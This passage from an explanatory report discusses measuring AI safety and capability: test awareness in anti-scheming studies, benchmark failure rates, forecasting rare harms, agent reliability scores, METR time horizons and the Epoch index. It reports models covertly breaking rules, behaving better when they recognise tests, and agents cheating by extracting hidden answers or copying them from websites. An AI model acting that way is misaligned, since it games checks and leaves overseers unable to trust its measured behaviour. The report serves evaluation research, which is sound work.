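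An AI system can show the same pattern without anyone programming it to. Language models learn from large amounts of text, including descriptions of AI tests, and developers train them further by rewarding good results. Some models can tell that a prompt is probably a test because the scenario is too neat or contains an obvious temptation.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI studied how this affects a safety measurement in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025). They counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information from the user, and trained two OpenAI models to reason through a set of principles against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

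However, the models' written reasoning often included remarks that the situation looked like a test. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers altered the reasoning so that it either did or did not describe the situation as a test. Covert actions became rarer in the first case and more common in the second. The researchers therefore could not rule out that better recognition of tests explained part of the improvement.

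A model's measured failure rate can fall simply because the model recognises more of the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 percent of cases that it recognises as tests and in 2 percent of all others. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured failure rate is 1.05 percent. If a new version recognises 90 percent of them but is otherwise identical, the measured rate drops to 0.29 percent. In real use, where there are no tests to recognise, both versions misbehave in about 2 percent of cases. A developer who trains several such versions and releases the one with the lowest measured rate would choose the one that is best at recognising tests.

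In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources to measure how well models distinguish tests from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human baseline. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is increasingly common for them to make this distinction.

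By February 2026, test awareness had interfered with an outside safety review. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document it published with the model, describes preliminary tests by Apollo Research. Apollo saw no clear cases of severe misbehaviour, but the model frequently mentioned that it was being tested. Because of this, Apollo did not think it could conclude much either way without substantial further experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo's decision does not establish that the model behaved worse outside tests.

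Rates of stated awareness are also hard to interpret. A model may recognise a test without writing this down, so the rate can be too low. Training that discourages such remarks would lower the rate without reducing recognition. A remark about testing also doesn't always affect what the model does next. Anthropic used a more direct method on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing internal activity associated with recognising tests. Misbehaviour increased in some scenarios, which again suggests that recognition had improved the scores.

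### What should happen when the number is high

A risk metric is useful only if the bank acts on it. The losing streak at Goldman Sachs was useful because the firm responded to it. A bank that calculated VaR and never acted on it could avoid forced selling and most gaming, but it would have no reason to pay for the calculation. Banks therefore have to decide which consequences to attach to a number and how quickly those consequences should follow.

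A limit that triggers a review causes less forced selling than one that triggers a sale. In the bank example, VaR on the first day was $2.75 billion against a limit of $2.33 billion. If the banks had been allowed to exceed the limit by 20 percent for a few days while managers examined the positions, none would have had to sell, and the price would have fallen by 3 percent instead of 7.3 percent. This works only if the extra 20 percent is still unused when the shock arrives. Traders who treat it as part of their normal limit will be forced to sell as before. Discretion also has risks, as JPMorgan's raised limits show, so the person who grants an exception should not profit from it.

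Institutions can make it harder to improve a metric merely by changing its calculation if they require results under both the old and new methods. If JPMorgan had been required to publish its old and new VaR side by side for three months, its investors would have seen $132 million next to $66 million and asked why. Silicon Valley Bank could have been required to report its interest-rate risk under both deposit assumptions. Neither rule requires a better metric or proof of bad intent, and the main extra work is running two calculations.

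For AI systems, the equivalent is to keep some tests away from the people and processes that train the model, and not use those tests to choose between versions. This limits how far training can fit the model to the tests, although a model may still recognise an unfamiliar test from its general style. Developers can also make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real tasks, and compare the results with the model's behaviour in use. This comparison requires access to users' records, which raises privacy problems, and it comes too late to prevent harm from a model already in service.

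## Failure rates in AI safety tests: severity, exposure and rare events

A model's failure rate is the share of test cases in which it fails or does something harmful. Even if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, this rate can be a poor guide to the harm it will do. It depends on which prompts the testers chose, and it usually counts an insult and a recipe for poison as one failure each. It can also be zero for a fault that is too rare to show up in the tests but will appear every day once millions of people use the model.

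### From prompts to a percentage

A typical safety benchmark uses a fixed set of prompts, such as 500 requests for help with various crimes. The model being tested answers each one, and a judge, often another language model, labels each answer harmful or harmless. If the judge labels 15 of the 500 answers harmful, the failure rate is 3 percent. Some benchmarks put each request inside a jailbreak, a text designed to get past a model's safeguards, and report the share of attacks that succeed. Others report the share of requests that the model refuses, so a higher figure is better.

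A developer can easily repeat such a test on every new version of a model to see whether a change in training has made it easier to attack. But a low failure rate doesn't mean that a model is both safe and useful, because a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would have a failure rate of zero.

The judge's mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts will have a measured failure rate of about 1.08 percent, and one that does so once in 10,000 will have a rate of about 1.01 percent. The tenfold difference in risk nearly disappears because false alarms make up more than nine-tenths of both rates.

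### What 210 benchmarks leave out

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 of them (81 percent) covered only predefined, known risks. Another 33 tested for new forms of familiar problems, for instance by automatically rewriting prompts until one got past the safeguards. Five tested problems that machine-learning researchers know well but safety testers tend to overlook, such as how a model copes with data unlike its training data. Only two tested for failures nobody had foreseen.

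Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios included an entry, with an estimated probability, for scenarios nobody has thought of, but a benchmark score has no equivalent. Sixty-eight percent of the benchmarks test a single exchange with one model, so they could not have detected the coordination among hundreds of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

Severity gets even less attention. Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79 percent) rely mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 use their authors' judgement or labels from a language model, or give no reason. Their levels are often only ranks, like the ratings that car makers multiplied.

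Nearly all the benchmarks (198) acknowledge uncertainty, but most do so only in a disclaimer. Few give a range around the score, although the calculation is simple. If a model refuses 89 percent of 500 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 86 to 92 percent. That interval accounts only for chance in which prompts were selected, not for possible differences between the test prompts and real requests.

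A safety score is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. Yu and colleagues describe safety scores as proxies of proxies. Test designers first replace a harm such as discrimination with a few invented situations, and then replace the situations with a number. In one question from a bias test, a model reads about a slim patient and an obese one and is asked which has had healthy habits recently. A model could answer it well and still give obese patients worse medical advice. Cutting a model's toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 may not halve the harm to its users, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to harm.

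Sorting benchmarks into these groups takes judgement, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. Yu and colleagues recommend in their review treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and adding a safety margin. This makes sense only if the prompts are no harder than real ones. A test consisting only of jailbreaks can give a failure rate far above what ordinary users will encounter.

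### A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses

Suppose a model has a fault that appears once in 10,000 uses, and a developer tests it on 1,000 prompts that resemble real use. The chance that the test misses the fault is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

or about 90 percent. In a million uses, the developer should expect the fault to appear 100 times.

A test without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. But a rate just under that limit would produce almost 3,000 failures in a million uses.

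| Prompts, with no failures | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 fault | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.03% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.01% | 100 |

The developer would need about three million prompts without a failure to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million. Twenty-four successful shuttle flights were likewise too few to settle NASA's dispute over the risk.

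The limits in the table are calculated as if every prompt were an independent draw from real use. If the 1,000 prompts are rewordings of 50 situations, and the model treats all versions of a situation alike, the developer has only 50 trials, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3 percent to about 6 percent. Jailbreak prompts are harder than ordinary use, so a model that withstands 1,000 of them probably fails less than 0.3 percent of the time with ordinary users, though an attacker who keeps trying new methods may still get through.

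### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Testers can learn more from each prompt by sending it many times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They use these probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet occurred in a test.

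The largest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to grow with the size of the set, since a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective prompt. To forecast this growth, they convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher p gives a higher score. For the most dangerous prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ falls roughly along a straight line:

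log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line. The tester fits the line to the ten highest scores and extends it to prompts too rare to have appeared in the test.

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts. The tenth most dangerous elicits a harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and the most dangerous with probability 1 in 1,000. A line through these two points implies that −log p, where p is the probability for the most dangerous prompt, shrinks by a quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The most dangerous of 10,000 prompts should then have a probability of about 1 in 180, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1 in 50. A tester who had sent each of the 1,000 prompts only once would probably have seen no harmful answer.

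To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models were to produce a particular harmful text in reply. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72 percent. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

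In a safety forecast, underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The method underestimated the true value 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries rather than just the highest scores. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key term for the substance. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

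Many small probabilities can also add up to a serious risk. If users send 100,000 queries and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 percent.

The forecasts rely on queries in use coming from the same distribution as those in the test. Attackers who learn from their failures break this assumption, and so does a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them. A line through ten points also depends heavily on which prompts were in the sample, and the method gives no margin of error. The researchers checked the method on query sets at most about a thousand times as large as the test. Popular models answer billions of queries a day, so a forecast from 1,000 test queries would have to extend the line at least a millionfold.

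Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested only Anthropic's models from 2024. Even so, a rough forecast is more useful than assuming there is no risk because a small test produced no failures.

### The worst 5 percent of answers

How often a failure occurs matters less if the failure is trivial. If judges grade answers by severity, testers can examine the worst ones separately. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) ranked eleven language models by the average of their worst cases, which amounts to applying expected shortfall (ES) to answers instead of financial losses.

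Each model answered the same 901 prompts on sensitive social topics. Three other language models, or in some cases the same ones, acted as judges and rated every answer for bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliable claims. After converting the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and combining the judges' views, the researchers calculated

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

L = −log(1 − H)

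where h₁ to h₄ are the four ratings. An answer rated 0.5 for bias, 0.2 for unfair treatment and 0 for the rest has an H of 0.6 and an L of about 0.92. The logarithm separates the worst answers, which all have an H close to 1.

The main measure is the average of L over the worst 5 percent of prompts, or about 45 prompts per model. It ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B. The results provide little support for Abhishek and colleagues' argument that ordinary averages hide important differences of this kind. Among the eleven models, the plain average of L puts 54 of the 55 pairs in the same order as the worst-case average. The exception is Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and this could be due to chance, because their plain averages are almost tied, at 0.45 and 0.46, and the confidence intervals for their worst-case averages overlap. The average of H, which doesn't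 use the logarithm, gives the same order as the worst-case average for 53 pairs.

The paper uses GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek Chat as an example of the worst-case measure reversing a decision, but the two models rank seventh and eighth on both measures. Its abstract also reports that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their worst cases. In its table, however, every pair with a twofold difference in worst cases also has averages that differ by a factor of at least 2.8.

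The logarithm explains part of this agreement, because it makes severe answers count heavily in the plain average too. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the worst 5 percent of answers account for more than half of that average. But the main reason is probably that models whose most severe answers were worse also gave worse answers the rest of the time. This need not be true of other systems. For example, a trader who loses little on most days can still lose a great deal on her worst day.

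Abhishek and colleagues suggest setting a limit on the measure, so that a company rejects any model whose worst cases exceed the company's tolerance. Five of the eleven models would pass with a limit of 4, and the same five would pass with a limit of 0.6 on the plain average.

The ranking also depends on the judges and the prompts. Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models being ranked. Leaving out either one's ratings changed the order of three pairs of models, while leaving out those of the third judge, GPT-5.1, changed none. The difference was statistically significant for 44 of the 55 pairs. Differences between prompts explained about 26 percent of the variation in L, and differences between models explained 14 percent. The worst 5 percent come only from these 901 prompts, so they may not include a model's most serious fault.

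### From a failure rate to a sum of money

To estimate harm in use, testers also need to know the exposure, or how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues took the refusal rates of twenty models from 2023 and 2024 on AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. For each kind of request, they multiplied the share each model did not refuse by the share of such requests in WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots.

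Claude 3 Opus did not refuse 31 percent of the benchmark's requests for sexual content and 17 percent of those involving violence or extremism. But requests for sexual content made up 5.9 percent of the real exchanges, compared with 0.8 percent for violence and extremism. In every 1,000 queries, the model would therefore answer about 18.5 requests for sexual content and 1.4 involving violence or extremism, an almost fourteenfold difference.

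Yu and colleagues write that this method preserves the ranking of models. That is true within one category, but not when the categories in the table (self-harm, hate, sexual content and violence) are added together.

| | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average refusal rate across the four categories | 85% | 83% |
| Requests answered per 1,000 real queries | 20 | 14 |

Claude 3 Opus has the higher average refusal rate, but Llama 3 8B refuses more of the sexual requests, which are by far the most common. One answer that helps someone plan an attack may do more harm than many explicit stories, so these rates alone don't show that Llama is safer. A comparison of total harm must also account for severity.

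In a second example, Yu and colleagues estimate the yearly cost of copyright claims for a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries. They multiply five factors, each rounded to a whole or half power of ten.

| Factor | Estimate | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts that produce copyrighted text | 0.6% | 10⁻² |
| Queries that contain a jailbreak | 0.9% | 10⁻² |
| Copyright complaints that become lawsuits | 0.2% | 10⁻³ |
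| Queries per year | 3.65 million | 10^6.5 |
| Typical court award | $31,591 | 10^4.5 |

The product is about $10,000 a year. Yu and colleagues call this an expected value, but they calculate it using the middle of the award range on a logarithmic scale. Most awards in their data fell between about $345 and $2.9 million, and a few very large ones raise the ordinary average. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the average is about $400,000, and the expected cost exceeds $100,000 a year. Yu and colleagues explain that they wanted to represent typical conditions, not rare, catastrophic awards. But an expected loss has to include those rare awards, which account for most of the loss here.

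The calculation also assumes that every infringing answer leads to a complaint, which pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. Most answers stay in private conversations that no copyright owner sees. The example is meant to illustrate the method, and its result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Are the extra estimates worth having?

Critics can reasonably object that estimating severity and exposure adds error. If each of the five factors could be three times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of about 12 when the errors are independent, and 243 when they are all in the same direction. By contrast, a failure rate from a large test may be accurate to within a few percent, at least for the prompts in that test.

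Yu and colleagues attribute to Dobbe the deeper objection that AI failures arise from interactions among people, software and institutions, so multiplying probabilities may give false assurance. They reply that the same is true of nuclear plants and aircraft. Engineers in those fields still use rough probabilities to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of risk, then add safety margins.

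AI developers have little data on harm comparable to the decades of pooled equipment records available to nuclear engineers. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes borrowing a loss distribution from a similar system without AI, such as conventional warehouse robots. The analyst adds a small probability of an extreme failure and revises the estimates as data arrive.

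The probability added for extreme failures can affect the expected loss more than all the borrowed data. If ordinary losses average $10 per task and an extreme failure costs $1 million, the expected loss is about $20 per task when extreme failures occur in 1 in 100,000 tasks, but $110 when they occur in 1 in 10,000. The analyst has to choose between such probabilities largely by judgement.

A failure rate that leaves out severity and exposure still involves judgements about both. It gives an insult the same weight as a recipe for poison, and it weights each kind of request by the number of prompts in the benchmark rather than by how often people make it. If two harms differ a thousandfold in severity, an estimate of the difference that is wrong by a factor of 12 is still much better than treating them as equal.

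A developer needs estimates of exposure and severity to decide which of several harms to reduce first, or whether a model is safe enough to release. She can compare two models on the same harm, with the same users, by failure rate alone, because exposure and severity are the same for both. If the estimated risks of several harms differ by less than the likely error, she should not rank them. If she published the failure rate for each harm separately, with a range for its exposure and severity, a hospital or a bank could also replace her estimates with figures for its own users.

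## Headline capability scores and the reliability of AI agents

Suppose two AI agents both succeed in 80 percent of their runs on a set of tasks. One always fails the same fifth of the tasks and completes the rest. The other fails at random, with a one-in-five chance on each run. If both attempt every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 80 percent of the tasks, while the second does so on only about 33 percent (0.8⁵).

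A company could find out which tasks the steady agent fails and give those to a person, but it would have to check all of the erratic agent's work. If a correct result is easy to recognise, though, the erratic agent is more useful, because it can try again and will fail five times in a row on only about one task in 3,000. Benchmark designers write pass@5 for the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in five attempts, and pass^5 for the share it completes all five times. Both are 80 percent for the steady agent. For the erratic agent, pass@5 is almost 100 percent and pass^5 is 33 percent.

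### Twelve measures of reliability

Most benchmarks report only an agent's average score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures what that average leaves out. The Princeton group tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026 (a preprint had covered 14) on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The group used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

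Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was in its result. They calculated twelve measures in four groups.

| Dimension | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions, and use of resources such as time and money across repeated runs |
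| Robustness (3) | Success with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions, each as a share of normal success |
| Predictability (3) | Stated confidence against actual success, by calibration, discrimination and Brier score |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

For outcome consistency, let p be the share of an agent's runs on one task that succeed. The task's score is

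(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The steady agent therefore scores 1. The erratic agent would score 0.36 after very many runs, but its expected score after five is about 0.49, because on some tasks all five runs agree by luck. Five runs thus make an erratic agent look somewhat more consistent than it is.

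The preprint's formula gave a score of zero to any task whose five runs did not all agree. Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the final paper corrects it.

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds in about 80 percent of the cases in which it claims 80 percent confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. If the erratic agent claims 80 percent confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its claims don't help anyone decide which results to check. The Brier score reflects both properties:

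1 − average of (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With a constant claim of 80 percent, the erratic agent scores 0.84. The steady agent could score 1 if it knew which tasks it fails.

### How much reliability has improved

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to solve a problem and doesn't always use the same one. Agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone merely rephrased the request.

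The group's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives scores averaged over the two benchmarks. The table compares the least accurate of the 15 agents with the most accurate.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
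| Safety (reported separately) | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency shows only small gains, but predictability differs almost twofold between these agents. Robustness had little room to improve, since even the weakest agent scores 0.92. Part of the contrast between accuracy and reliability therefore comes from how the measures are scaled, and the finding about consistency is firmer than the one about overall reliability.

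The paper's measure of predictability, the Brier score, depends partly on accuracy, although the paper describes its measures as independent of it. An agent that always claims its true average success rate gets a Brier score of 0.75 if that rate is 50 percent and 0.91 if it is 90 percent, so better accuracy alone should have raised predictability. The most accurate agent is also not good at judging its own work. Its discrimination is 0.54, close to guessing, and its Brier score of 0.81 is below the 0.84 it would have got by claiming 80 percent every time.

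These results come from few tasks, particularly on τ-bench. If an agent gets the same result on a task every time, as the steady one does, five runs of 26 tasks give no more information about its accuracy than one run, and a success rate of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points. The group also used only one harness per benchmark. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and controls what information it receives, and a different one might have given different results.

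Princeton researchers report that the GAIA harness let agents reach a file containing the correct answers, and that many agents went straight to websites that had copied them. An agent that looks up the answer will appear both accurate and consistent. The researchers blocked both routes for the final version.

That version added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. As of late November 2026, the tracker had no results for later models such as GPT-6 Astra, so it cannot show whether the pattern has continued.

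### Safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. If safety were a fourth component with equal weight, an agent whose safety score fell from 1.00 to 0.96 would see its overall score drop by only 0.01. They propose treating safety as a constraint, so that good results elsewhere cannot offset any deterioration in it.

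However, the safety score is itself an average:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

The score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 percent of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits a serious violation in 1 percent. The paper credits this product to Kaplan and Garrick, but they held that one number was not enough. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the harm from agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A scale that counts the worst violation as only four times as bad as a minor one cannot represent that. The 2026 paper also proposes measuring whether people can stop an agent and recover from what it has done.

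The overall reliability score can mislead even when it leaves out safety. One agent on the tracker succeeds in 27.6 percent of runs and scores 0.76, while another succeeds in 52.8 percent and scores 0.73. Someone choosing by this score would pick the first agent, which succeeds about half as often and breaks a rule in 16 percent of tasks, compared with 7 percent for the second. Rabanser and colleagues advise users to look at the individual measures and change the weights to suit their purpose, which is good advice for anyone choosing an agent.

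A perfect model would be reliable, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent, but current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, so a capable agent may still be unreliable. How much reliability an agent needs depends on its use. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can tolerate an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of tasks, but an airline that lets an agent issue refunds unattended cannot. For brainstorming, consistency may even be a drawback.

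### METR's time horizon

METR's 50 percent time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of time, a unit most people understand. It is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it is not how long the model can keep working.

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the tasks come from three collections, which range from small steps in computer work to research engineering in machine learning, and each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

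P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β describes how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. On the same curve, the 80 percent horizon is h × 4^(−1/β).

The gap between the two horizons can be large. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, though a later correction to the statistical model lowered the 50 percent figure somewhat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80 percent figure the more useful one for deciding how much work to hand over without review, but an agent that fails one task in five still needs supervision. On the curve through both points, β is about 0.53, and a 95 percent success rate corresponds to tasks of about three minutes. That last figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

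A horizon also does not show whether the model fails the same half of the long tasks every time or fails each of them half the time. The repeated runs could help settle this.

### Eleven hours or two hundred and seventy

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated more often on METR's standard harness than any other public model METR had tested. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

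| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The way testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent if the tester discards those attempts, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. If the success rate falls as slowly with task length as it does for Claude Opus 4.6, raising it from 40 to 80 percent at every length multiplies the horizon by about thirty.

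Each rule also measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model finishes the work within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model can satisfy an automatic scorer. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

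METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. For someone deciding whether to give the model access to company systems, the high rate of cheating probably matters more than any of the three horizons.

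### How precise are the horizons?

Honest results also leave considerable uncertainty. METR usually treats the average time of the people who completed a task as the task's exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in these times. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that affects all models alike shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the author could not test.

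The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can add different amounts of difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

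METR has also been running out of tasks that the best models cannot do. In January 2026, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Its progress report for February already described the larger collection as "nearly saturated". METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

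In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam argues from data about AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models complete much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. From June to October, the length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than those extrapolations predicted. Company records are not a controlled test, since employees choose which tasks to hand over. Still, benchmarks need tasks that a computer can score, and these tend to be tidier than real work. METR's time horizon is good for following progress on such tasks over several years, but it is a poor basis for deciding how long an agent can work without supervision.

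### Many benchmarks, one index

A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, joins many benchmarks into one scale that covers both. It borrows a method from school testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has one capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

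expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that come closest to all the known scores.

Suppose model X took only an easy benchmark and scored 73 percent, while model Y took only a hard one and scored 50 percent. Model Z took both, scoring 50 percent on the easy benchmark and 27 percent on the hard one. Let both slopes be 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty 0. Model X then has a capability of 1 and model Z a capability of 0. Z's score of 27 percent puts the hard benchmark's difficulty at 1, so model Y also has a capability of 1, the same as X, although X and Y never took the same test.

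The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a 20-point difference represents a gap as large as the one between those two models. A score of 150 does not mean 15 percent more capability than a score of 130.

This method assumes that one underlying ability explains the scores, so a model that excels at mathematics but writes poor code can get the same index as one with the opposite strengths. Unlike most composite scores, the index has no hand-set weights, but the choice of benchmarks has a similar effect, since an index built mainly from mathematics and coding tests will mainly measure those skills. Because the inputs are averages, the index also cannot distinguish a consistent agent from an erratic one with the same average score.

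The index is most useful for measuring the pace of progress as individual benchmarks are introduced and retired. METR used it this way in a November 2026 report on Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had been gaining points on the company's own version of the index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR's own range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, is wider than the interval from the index alone. Outsiders can't check that range because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

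### One model, two harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model had two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of them, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, explains that the scores came from different harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

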